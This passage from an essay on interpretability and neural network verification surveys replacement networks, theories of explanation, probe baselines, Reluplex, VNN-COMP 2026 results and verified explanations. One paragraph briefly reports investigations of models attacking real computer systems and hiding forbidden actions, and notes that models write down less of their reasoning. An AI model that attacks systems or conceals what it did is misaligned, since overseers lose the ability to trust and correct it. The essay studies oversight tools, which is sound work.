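| Model | Replacement network | Minor rewording, average over layers | Major rewording, average over layers | Major rewording, worst layer |
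|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
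| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% for minor rewording and 95% for major rewording, both from the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder. The other replacement networks were more stable. Even so, the best average overlap under major rewording was 0.54, which means that about six of the 20 strongest features changed. All these figures come from a search for bad rewordings that may have missed worse ones, so the true worst-case overlap could be lower.

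A low overlap doesn't by itself show that a replacement network is unfaithful. If rewording changes what the model computes, a faithful replacement should show different features. Conversely, a replacement that always showed the same features would score a perfect overlap and reveal nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far the replacement's output could differ from what it imitates. For a sparse autoencoder, they looked for the smallest δ such that

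every number in h − SAE(h) lies between −δ and δ

for all activations h in a region around those of the original and reworded sentences. A search for bad cases gives a lower limit on δ, and a verifier gives an upper limit.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven upper bound on the error δ was typically below 1. Rewording the input changes the model's own activations by similar amounts, so an error of that size is not small. The upper and lower bounds both rose in later layers, so the growing mismatch is not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

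They then retrained the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 to match the model throughout such regions, not only on ordinary examples. The upper limit on δ fell by about 90%. The new autoencoder also used 81% fewer active features, which should make it easier to read. Yet they could prove robustness to rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word fragment for 21% of minor rewordings. Retraining a replacement can't make the original model more stable. A replacement that closely matches the model can still give an incomplete explanation, because if it has too few features, it may have none for the unsafe behaviour an auditor is looking for.

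### Complete explanation as a goal

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes complete explanation its main goal. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do internally at other levels of abstraction. This work is urgent partly because models are writing down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

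Much of the new work at Anthropic consists of investigating particular incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. Investigators can make progress on these questions without explaining the whole network. But an investigation begins only after someone notices that the model did something it shouldn't have, so it relies on at least an informal specification.

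Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks' own units are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes an estimate from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of units had one main job, counting each unit's positive and negative responses separately. The commentary calls this solid work but rejects the conclusion that interpretability will soon be solved, and warns that the figure isn't directly comparable with much lower earlier ones. If the estimate holds up, researchers could read many features directly from the network, without a replacement that might misrepresent it. They would still have to work out how the units combine to produce an answer.

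## Are explanations of networks scientific models?

Even if researchers knew what every unit in a network does, they would still have to decide how much detail to include in an explanation. A full record of one run, with every weight and activation, amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and think it is usually a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Like scientific models, more useful explanations give a simplified description.

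### Omissions and deliberate falsehoods

A physicist's model of a pendulum represents a real weight on a string. It leaves out the weight's colour, which doesn't affect the swing. It may also include deliberate falsehoods, called *idealisations*, such as the absence of air resistance. Physicists still use the model because it predicts the swing well enough for most purposes, and they add air resistance when they need to know how soon the pendulum will stop.

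Explanations of networks leave things out too. Nanda and colleagues' five circles don't account for all the variation in their network's scores, and the explanation omits whatever produces the rest. For an idealisation, suppose that training produces a slightly inaccurate version of network A:

0.98y + 1.01 · ReLU(x − y)

For x = 5 and y = 3, this network returns 4.96. The explanation "it starts with y and adds any amount by which x exceeds y" predicts 5, because it treats both multipliers as 1. If the specification is "return the larger number", the network is wrong by 0.04. The difference also counts against the explanation as a model of the network, but researchers who know about it may keep the explanation because it is simpler than a corrected one and accurate enough for their purpose.

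Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what it is for. Someone who wants to steer a network needs less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour. The best explanation also depends on the assumptions behind the method. For example, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features combine linearly and that only a few are active at a time.

An explanation also has to establish what the network's activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representing a property from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the network respond to an input as if it had the property when it doesn't. In network G, which adds three numbers in one step, the disconnected unit v = a + b − c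 carries information about the inputs but fails the second condition, because the output doesn't depend on it.

### Complete access to the system

Anyone who has a network's files can read every weight, repeat a run exactly and change any activation, whereas meteorologists have incomplete measurements of a storm and can't run the same storm twice. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers know how the network was trained and can design future networks to be easier to study. Kästner and Crook therefore expect faster progress with networks than neuroscientists have made with the brain.

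Because of this access, researchers simplify a network mainly so that people can understand it, whereas meteorologists simplify the weather partly because they lack data. Researchers can also measure how far their simplification departs from the network on any input they try, although they can't try every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a reversal of the usual order, since natural scientists look for mathematics that fits what they observe, while interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and need experiments to understand it.

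### Networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook argue that people should study sufficiently complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Their approach comes from the *new mechanist* school in the philosophy of science, which holds that explaining a phenomenon requires finding the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organised. They recommend three strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks the behaviour into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the behaviour from those parts.

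Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others. The researchers first made images that strongly activated particular units, and grouped the units by what each seemed to detect. In one layer they found units that responded to curves. They then traced the connections back to the input and found that simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which later units combine into curves. This circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters.

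The units might instead have been detecting a few particular curved objects. To rule this out, the researchers showed the network artificial curves and found that the units' response didn't depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand to implement the proposed mechanism, and its units responded to test images much as the originals did. This shows only that the mechanism can produce such responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses it comes from the traced connections.

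Kästner and Crook think this kind of work can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. The image model CLIP could mistake an apple with a label reading "phone" for a phone. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones easy to predict.

### Whether intended function belongs in the explanation

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends the same strategies. Stricter mechanists object that an explanation should include every physical part that matters, whereas a network is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies that the explanation can be a *mechanism sketch*, which deliberately omits some physical structure. Such a sketch is usually enough, but hardware matters when, for instance, a slow processor makes a self-driving car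 react too late.

Rabiza's other reply is that networks are *teleofunctional* mechanisms, or mechanisms with a purpose. Their purpose is to compute, by transforming numbers according to a rule learned in training. On this view, researchers can take a network apart to find out whether it fulfils its intended function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, exclude purposes from mechanistic explanation. They don't count "The heart exists to pump blood" as mechanistic, because it gives the heart's purpose but leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles that move the blood.

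The disagreement matters for the faulty network, y + ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x − y − 100). Its second unit subtracts any amount by which x − y exceeds 100, regardless of what the developers wanted, and this is a fault only because it violates the specification.

Rabiza doesn't make clear whether the relevant purpose is the rule set by training or the one the developers had in mind. If it is the rule set by training, returning 200 for x = 250 and y = 100 serves that purpose, so it can't be a malfunction. If it is the developers' purpose, the specification becomes part of the explanation, and a researcher who looks only for parts that serve the purpose may dismiss the second unit as noise. It seems safer to describe the mechanism without referring to its intended function, and then judge it against the specification.

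### Whether there is one true explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its *ur-explanation*. They define this as the ideal explanation of the network's behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Faithfulness is therefore well defined, even when researchers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful.

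They defend this with an argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true. If theories about electrons were far from the truth, the argument goes, it would be a miracle that they predict new results so well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice:

- A network makes accurate predictions about data it has never seen. This would be a miracle if its internal structures didn't roughly correspond to structures in the world.
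- Suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations at every layer and interventions confirm what those activations represent. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which is harder to accept. Their argument supports approximate truth at most, and two different explanations can both be approximately true. They suggest that Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition might be faithful in this sense. Palumbo and colleagues checked that account, and whether it passed depended on how strictly they compared it with the network. So even if only one ur-explanation exists, researchers still need to decide how strict the comparison should be before they can tell whether an explanation matches the ur-explanation.

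*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism* to neural networks. On this view, a good theory must agree with everything people have observed but need not be true about anything they can't observe. The theory of a network is a *surrogate*, a simpler and more readable model whose outputs must match the network's on every available observation. A single disagreement makes the surrogate inadequate until someone updates it. Its makers must also record their assumptions and every change so that outsiders can check them.

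Müller and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts from shell measurements whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, is old enough to harvest. Developers, fish farmers and auditors have different questions about the network, but they could all use the same surrogate instead of getting separate explanations that might conflict. Müller and colleagues do not claim that the surrogate shows how the network reaches its decisions.

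By this standard, "it returns the larger number" is an adequate theory of networks A, B and C. It is also adequate for the faulty network until someone tries x = 250 and y = 100 and has to revise it. The surrogate is therefore a model of behaviour. It may start as a copy of the specification, but it has to change once someone observes the network departing from the specification.

Van Fraassen's distinction between what people can and can't observe is hard to apply to networks, because people with access can observe every activation. Müller and colleagues allow measurements from inside the network to count as observations. If researchers counted every activation as an observation and required the surrogate to reproduce them all, the test would be close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's. The two sides would still disagree about whether passing the test is a reason to believe anything more than that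 the surrogate matches the activations.

### Explanations as answers to causal questions

Méloux and colleagues also treat explanations as surrogates, but the surrogates have to answer questions about interventions as well as about ordinary behaviour. Researchers have to make three choices: which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The error of an explanation e is then

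L(e) = average, over the chosen questions, of the difference between the network's answer and e's answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case in which the questions are swaps of activations between two runs and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. The accuracy is then 1 − L.

Once researchers have made these choices, there is an objective answer to which explanation has the lowest error. But several explanations may tie, in which case the task is not *identifiable*. Suppose that two units, u and v, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only one of the units to zero never changes the output, so "u carries the answer" and "v carries the answer" both fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't break the tie, because each explanation's circuit contains one unit.

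Interventions can distinguish between tied explanations. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets u to 1, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that mentions only v predicts 0. Setting v to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only u. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts both results correctly. When some explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can rule out rival explanations but cannot introduce new ones. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

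Méloux and colleagues don't reject realism, but they point out that a realist who wants to find the network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. They doubt that such evidence exists for many common methods. Where it doesn't, they want researchers to report all the explanations that fit the evidence, not just the one their method found.

### Choosing between explanations that fit

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by looking at other qualities, such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect these qualities into a list of *explanatory virtues*, which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. Accuracy is how well the explanation fits the data it was based on, and fruitfulness is how well it fits data that came later. A unifying explanation accounts for many observations together. An explanation is *hard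 to vary* if no small edit would improve the quantity

log(accuracy) − complexity.

For example, suppose someone thinks the faulty network returns the larger number, then sees it return 200 for x = 250 and y = 100. They could keep their explanation and add an exception for that pair. Or they could say that the network adds the difference between x and y, capped at 100, to y. Both explanations fit everything seen so far, but the second also correctly predicts 200 for x = 300 and y = 100, where the first would need another exception.

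Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate interpretability methods. They judge that circuit explanations do well on accuracy but poorly on unification, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Sparse autoencoders can be too easy to vary, since researchers can keep adding features without clear justification.

The virtues don't always determine which explanation to prefer. Méloux and colleagues note that swapping the units u and v leaves their example network unchanged, so no reasonable preference could favour one over the other. Simplicity may also be a poor guide, since training need not produce the simplest mechanism.

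### Comparing explanations with random networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument depends on a false explanation being unlikely to succeed. Méloux and colleagues propose a way to check this. Researchers run the same method on copies of the network with random weights, which can't contain any learned mechanism, and count how many score at least as well as the trained network. With B random copies, the result is

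p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means the method rarely does as well on a random network as on the trained one. If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

To show the need for such a test, they ran 300 film reviews through an untrained copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. They found apparently significant correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. They had deliberately left out the standard correction for multiple comparisons, which they expect would remove these correlations. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, like the detector in the Audi study. The probe predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

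They then applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time:

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Result against random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | BERT | No layer is significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | The final layers are significantly better |

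In the sentiment test, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, so the result depended on the choice of comparison. In the test with places, the copies kept the trained model's word representations and had random weights only in the later layers. The word representations alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

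Méloux and colleagues caution that a layer that fails the test may still contain the information. Much of what a probe finds is already in the words and survives random processing, so the test measures what the trained layers have added. A low p-value is evidence against the idea that any network of this design would give the same result, but a rival explanation of the trained network might pass the test just as easily.

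### Whether a false model can explain

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that explanations of complex networks must be wrong to some extent, because an explanation that matched the network completely would be the network itself. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, concludes that "explanation" is the wrong word, since scientific explanations are supposed to be true. He was responding to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who claimed in 2021 that four standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to deep networks of any complexity.

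The oldest of these accounts is Carl Hempel's, in which one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For a network, the weights would serve as the laws and the input as the facts. Páez objects that the weights are particular facts about one artefact, so they lack the generality of laws. Two of the others require causes or mechanisms. He thinks a network has neither in the required sense, because the numbers passed between its units are mathematical rather than physical.

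Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings of the weights can fit the same data equally well. This is a good reason not to infer the weights from behaviour, but anyone with the network's files can read them directly. His objection about causes is stronger against accounts that require physical processes than against interventionist accounts, in which a cause is roughly something that would change the outcome if it were changed. Activation patching relies only on the interventionist idea. Páez accepts that interventionist accounts don't need physical mechanisms, but he thinks current methods based on them are unreliable and show how to change an output without showing why it changes.

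Páez would rather aim for *understanding*, which he treats as the ability to use what one knows, for instance to predict what a system will do or to repair it. A surrogate can provide this if it is "true enough", in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase. One advantage is that researchers can test understanding. In a 2021 experiment he cites, people who were shown rules explaining a system's advice got better at identifying the factor behind the advice, but no better at predicting advice in new situations. By Páez's standard, the rules gave them only partial understanding.

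Whether a false model can explain a network seems to depend on what the model gets wrong. Treating 0.98 as 1 barely changes the explanation's predictions, even under intervention. But someone who describes network C as though it were network A will predict every output correctly and still be wrong about what happens when they set a unit to zero, so the description isn't accurate enough to use for repairing the network.

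### Specifying the kind of explanation

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, suggest that users should specify the kind of explanation they want before anyone builds a method to provide it. Their specification is therefore a requirement on the explanation, not on the network's behaviour. The idea comes from van Fraassen's theory of explanation, in which someone who asks "why?" wants to know why one thing is the case rather than certain alternatives. The question also has a *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of answer counts. Depending on who is asking, that may be a cause, a justification or a purpose.

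In Naik and Turán's scheme, the user supplies the relevance relation. The designer must then build an explainer that takes the network and an input and returns an explanation of the requested kind, or argue that this can't be done. For example, chemists use networks to classify molecules, represented as graphs of atoms and bonds. If they want to know which part of a molecule matters, the explainer should return a small piece of the graph that carries a lot of information about the classification. Chemists also have formal languages for describing patterns in molecules, and could use one to request a more detailed kind of explanation.

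Another example comes from forensics, where a *Bayesian network* can link evidence to hypotheses by probabilities. Investigators may find the calculation hard to follow and prefer arguments for and against a conclusion. In 2017, Timmer and colleagues developed a method that produces such arguments for some of these networks. Naik and Turán doubt that its logic is a good match for how people argue, but they acknowledge that their own approach leaves part of the problem to the user, and that finding out what users want may be difficult.

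Whether an explanation can be derived from a specification of behaviour therefore depends on the kind of explanation. Suppose a network that should return the larger of two numbers is given x = 5 and y = 3 and returns 5, and someone asks why it didn't return 3. If they want a justification, "because 5 is larger" is enough, since it follows from the specification and applies equally to networks A, B and C. A causal explanation such as "because a unit added the difference of 2 to y" is true of A but not of B, so finding the cause requires looking inside the network.

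A specification of the explanation can't supply its content either. The chemist's request determines that the answer will be a piece of a molecule, but the designer has to examine the network to find out which piece. The designer also risks giving a justification to someone who needs a cause. When the faulty network returns 50 for x = 50 and y = 20, "because 50 is larger" is a good justification, but it reveals nothing about the second unit.

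## Can a network be verified against a specification without being explained?

A verifier can check a network against its specification without anyone knowing how the network works. It can calculate an input, such as x = 250 and y = 100, for which the faulty network breaks its specification, even if nobody has noticed the network's second unit. For other networks, it can prove that no such input exists.

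### How a verifier proves a property

Network A computes y + ReLU(x − y). The property to prove is that its output is at most 1 whenever x and y both lie between 0 and 1.

The simplest method tracks the range of possible values through the network. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU unit outputs something between 0 and 1. Adding y, which is also between 0 and 1, gives an output between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property. The output could reach 2 only if y were 1 where the network adds it and 0 where the network subtracts it, which is impossible.

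*Bound propagation* usually loses less information, because it carries formulas in x and y through the network as well as ranges. When t is between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) never rises above the straight line (t + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of the unit gives

output ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

That is better than 2, but still not enough. The verifier therefore considers two cases:

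- If x ≥ y, the unit outputs x − y. The network's output is y + (x − y) = x, which is at most 1.
- If x < y, the unit outputs 0. The network's output is y, which is at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. They are also the two cases that an explanation of network A would state.

This procedure is an example of *branch and bound*, in which the verifier computes bounds, splits the problem where they are too loose, and computes new bounds for each part. It can split on whether a unit is on, as here, or divide up the range of an input. Dividing the inputs works less well in this example because when x and y are both between 1 − s and 1, the bound is 1 + s/2, which is above 1 however small s is. The verifier could still prove the weaker property "the output is at most 1.1" by dividing the inputs into 64 squares with sides of 1/8, since the highest bound is then 1.0625.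 That proof would be valid, but it would be a list of 64 bounds and would not show that the network compares x with y.

### Searching for a counterexample

A verifier can also write the network and the *opposite* of the property as a list of constraints, and search for numbers that satisfy them all. For network A the constraints are

0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, t = x − y, r = ReLU(t), y + r > 1.

Any solution to the constraints is a counterexample. If the search shows that there is no solution, the property holds. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls constraint-based methods *complete*, meaning they always reach an answer given enough time. Bound propagation without splitting is *approximate*, meaning it can prove a property but may end without an answer.

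Without the ReLU, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could easily solve these constraints. But each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

Reluplex postpones the splitting. It allows the two sides of r = ReLU(t) to differ temporarily, fixes these mismatches one unit at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

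Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU units. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover all the positions and speeds in between. These are some of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

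| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
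| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |

The second property failed on 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The verifier had correctly found a mismatch, but people had to decide whether the network or the property was at fault. They later judged the behaviour acceptable and gave up the property.

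### The scale of verification in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs each settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Those problems include the property about strong turns that Reluplex ran out of time on. The property was false in 47 of the 186 problems.

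The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Evidently, proving that a property holds is harder than finding a counterexample, and splitting helps greatly with the proofs.

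| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Network size alone doesn't determine how hard a verification problem is. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, so most units can't switch on or off. The transformer and CIFAR-100 problem sets also exclude problems that a simple method could prove, so the results understate how often verification succeeds on such networks.

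The networks are still much smaller than today's language models. The competition's problems about text use a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, whose input is 30 numbers representing a sentence. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings. A much larger language model produces the 30 numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

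A verification result is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Another program, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, while the winner could prove only 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the transformer set contains few false properties on which a mistake could be detected.

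Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers use exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run networks. A counterexample that only just violates the specification may be genuine on one machine but not on another.

A program that claims to have found a counterexample has to supply it, so the organisers can check it by running the network on it. They do not yet require evidence when a program claims that a property holds, though Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, but if it produced such proofs, a separate program could check them and people would not have to trust Vibecheck's code.

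### What a proof covers

If the verifier is correct, a proof gives certainty about the stated property on the stated inputs. Testing cannot provide this certainty, and most interpretability methods do not either, since researchers usually check their explanations on a sample of inputs.

A proof gives certainty only about the statement proved. For inputs between 0 and 1, "the output is at most 1" is true of networks A, B and C, of the faulty network, and of a network that always returns 0, so proving it doesn't identify which of these networks was tested.

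Suppose the developers instead state the full specification, that the output is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. For inputs between 0 and 100, a verifier will prove this for the faulty network, because the second unit never switches on. For inputs between 0 and 300, it will also check the case where both units are on and the output is y + 100. This is too low whenever x is more than 100 above y, and the verifier will return such a pair as a counterexample. So the verifier can find the fault without an explanation of the network, but only if the range it is given includes inputs that trigger the fault.

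This makes verification most useful when people know what they want to rule out, and much less useful for finding behaviour nobody thought to forbid, such as an assistant's habit of adding chocolate to recipes.

### Explanations of single decisions with a guarantee

Researchers can use the same verifiers to explain individual decisions. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) look for an *abductive explanation*, a set of input features that guarantees the network's decision whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, so that dropping any feature would destroy the guarantee.

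Suppose a system sounds an alarm if the larger of x and y is at least 4, where both lie between 0 and 10. It receives x = 5 and y = 3, and the alarm sounds. To explain this, a program goes through the features one at a time:

1. It keeps y = 3 and lets x vary. The verifier finds that x = 0 gives an output of 3 and no alarm, so x has to stay in the explanation.
2. It keeps x = 5 and lets y vary. The verifier proves that the output is always at least 5, so y can be left out.

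The explanation is "x = 5". It is correct, and it is the same for networks A, B and C because the program uses only the relation between inputs and outputs. An abductive explanation therefore has the guarantee that most interpretability explanations lack, but it identifies only which inputs a decision depended on, not how the network used them.

One decision can also have several such explanations, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes. If x = 5 and y = 6, either value is enough to trigger the alarm, and the program's explanation depends on which feature it tries to drop first. The order can affect the explanation's length too. Suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has a high income, or has both a steady job and savings. For an applicant with all three, "high income" and "steady job and savings" are both minimal explanations, but the first is shorter.

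Finding a minimal set takes one call to the verifier per feature, or 784 calls for a 28-by-28-pixel image, and each call requires solving a hard problem. Finding the *smallest* set is even harder because the number of calls can grow exponentially. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore regard minimal sets as the more practical goal.

In *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), features outside the explanation may change by at most ε. For a handwritten 2, the explanation includes some of the dark background as well as the white strokes, because white pixels there could have made the network classify the image as a 0 or a 3. A person would probably point only to the strokes. For each pixel in the explanation, the method also produces an altered image that the network classifies differently.

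An explanation without a guarantee can hide bias. For example, a heuristic method might indicate that a network diagnoses skin conditions from the lesions alone, when the network gives different diagnoses to people with similar lesions but different skin tones. However, when a guarantee covers only changes of up to ε, the explanation can be empty. If no such change anywhere in the picture can alter the decision, every pixel counts as irrelevant. This happens at any picture where the network fully meets its robustness specification, so the method can explain the decision there only with a larger ε.

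### Recent work on verified explanations

Much of the newer research tries to reduce the computation these explanations need or to make them more relevant. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. In their example, the class closest to a stop sign is "no passing", but the dangerous mistake is to classify it as a speed limit of 60. The user names the dangerous class, and the method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two. Starting from the top of the ranking, it then finds the longest run of pixels that can change by ε without the speed limit scoring higher than the stop sign.

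It searches by repeated halving, so it needs only about ten calls to the verifier for 784 pixels, but its guarantee is narrower. The guarantee holds only if the rest of the picture stays the same, and it doesn't rule out a third class scoring higher than the stop sign. The ranking is also heuristic, so the verifier confirms that these pixels can't cause the confusion by themselves, but not that they are the most important ones.

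*FAME* (2026) uses approximate bounds instead of exact verification, and produces explanations for a type of image network on which exact methods are intractable. If the bounds are too loose to show that a pixel is irrelevant, the pixel stays in the explanation, which may then be larger than necessary. The method includes a way to measure how far an explanation can be from a truly minimal one.

The network's design can also make the problem easier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) deals with networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. Suppose such a network approves a loan with 5 points to spare, and changing each of the four features could lower the score by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 points respectively. The first two can vary together without changing the decision, since they lower the score by at most 3 points, but no three can. The smallest explanation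 is therefore the last two features, and simple addition is enough to find it. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that smallest explanations remain tractable when features interact, if the interactions are few and overlap little.

### Is a proof that the specification holds an explanation?

One can argue that verifying a network also explains it. On Hempel's account, explaining is a kind of deducing, and a verifier deduces the property from the weights. The two-case proof for Network A supports this view, because it shows why the output never exceeds 1. Ordinary programs also provide a precedent. Albarghouthi describes how Alan Turing proved a factorial program correct in 1949 by proving a small result about each instruction and then combining the results. Proofs about neural networks follow the same pattern.

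The case against is that those small results explain much less when the proof is about a trained network. In the factorial loop, the assertion f = i! states what the variable f is for. A typical intermediate result about a trained network would be that some unit's input lies between −0.3 and 2.1, which doesn't explain what the unit is for. Reluplex split into cases more than 1.5 million times to check the first aircraft property. Katz and colleagues wanted automatic verification because people can't understand large networks, and such a proof doesn't help people understand them.

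A proof can also become longer for reasons unrelated to why the property holds. One set of competition problems uses Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but a property becomes harder to prove. Something similar is possible with network C. Its first two units carry the sum x + y, and for inputs between 0 and 1 neither of them ever switches. One can replace this pair with

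ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(1 − x − y) + 1,

which also equals x + y. The new units do switch, so in the case x ≥ y the bounds now give 1.25 instead of 1, and the verifier has to split again on whether x + y is more than 1. That has nothing to do with why the output is at most 1. Someone explaining the network would say that the two units together carry the sum, and would need no extra case.

Each answer seems right about some proofs. The two cases for network A explain the result because a researcher can use them for other purposes, such as predicting what happens if the unit is set to zero. The 64 squares establish almost the same property, but a researcher can't use them to predict anything else about the network. Verifiers search for any cases that settle the question, so a proof about a large network would be readable only by luck, unless researchers already had an explanation and built the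 proof around it.

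## Can an explanation be turned into a proof or an estimate that the specification holds?

The two-case proof about network A is short and readable because it follows the network's mechanism. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to get the same benefit for trained networks by first working out the mechanism and then building proofs around it.

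### Proofs built on a mechanism

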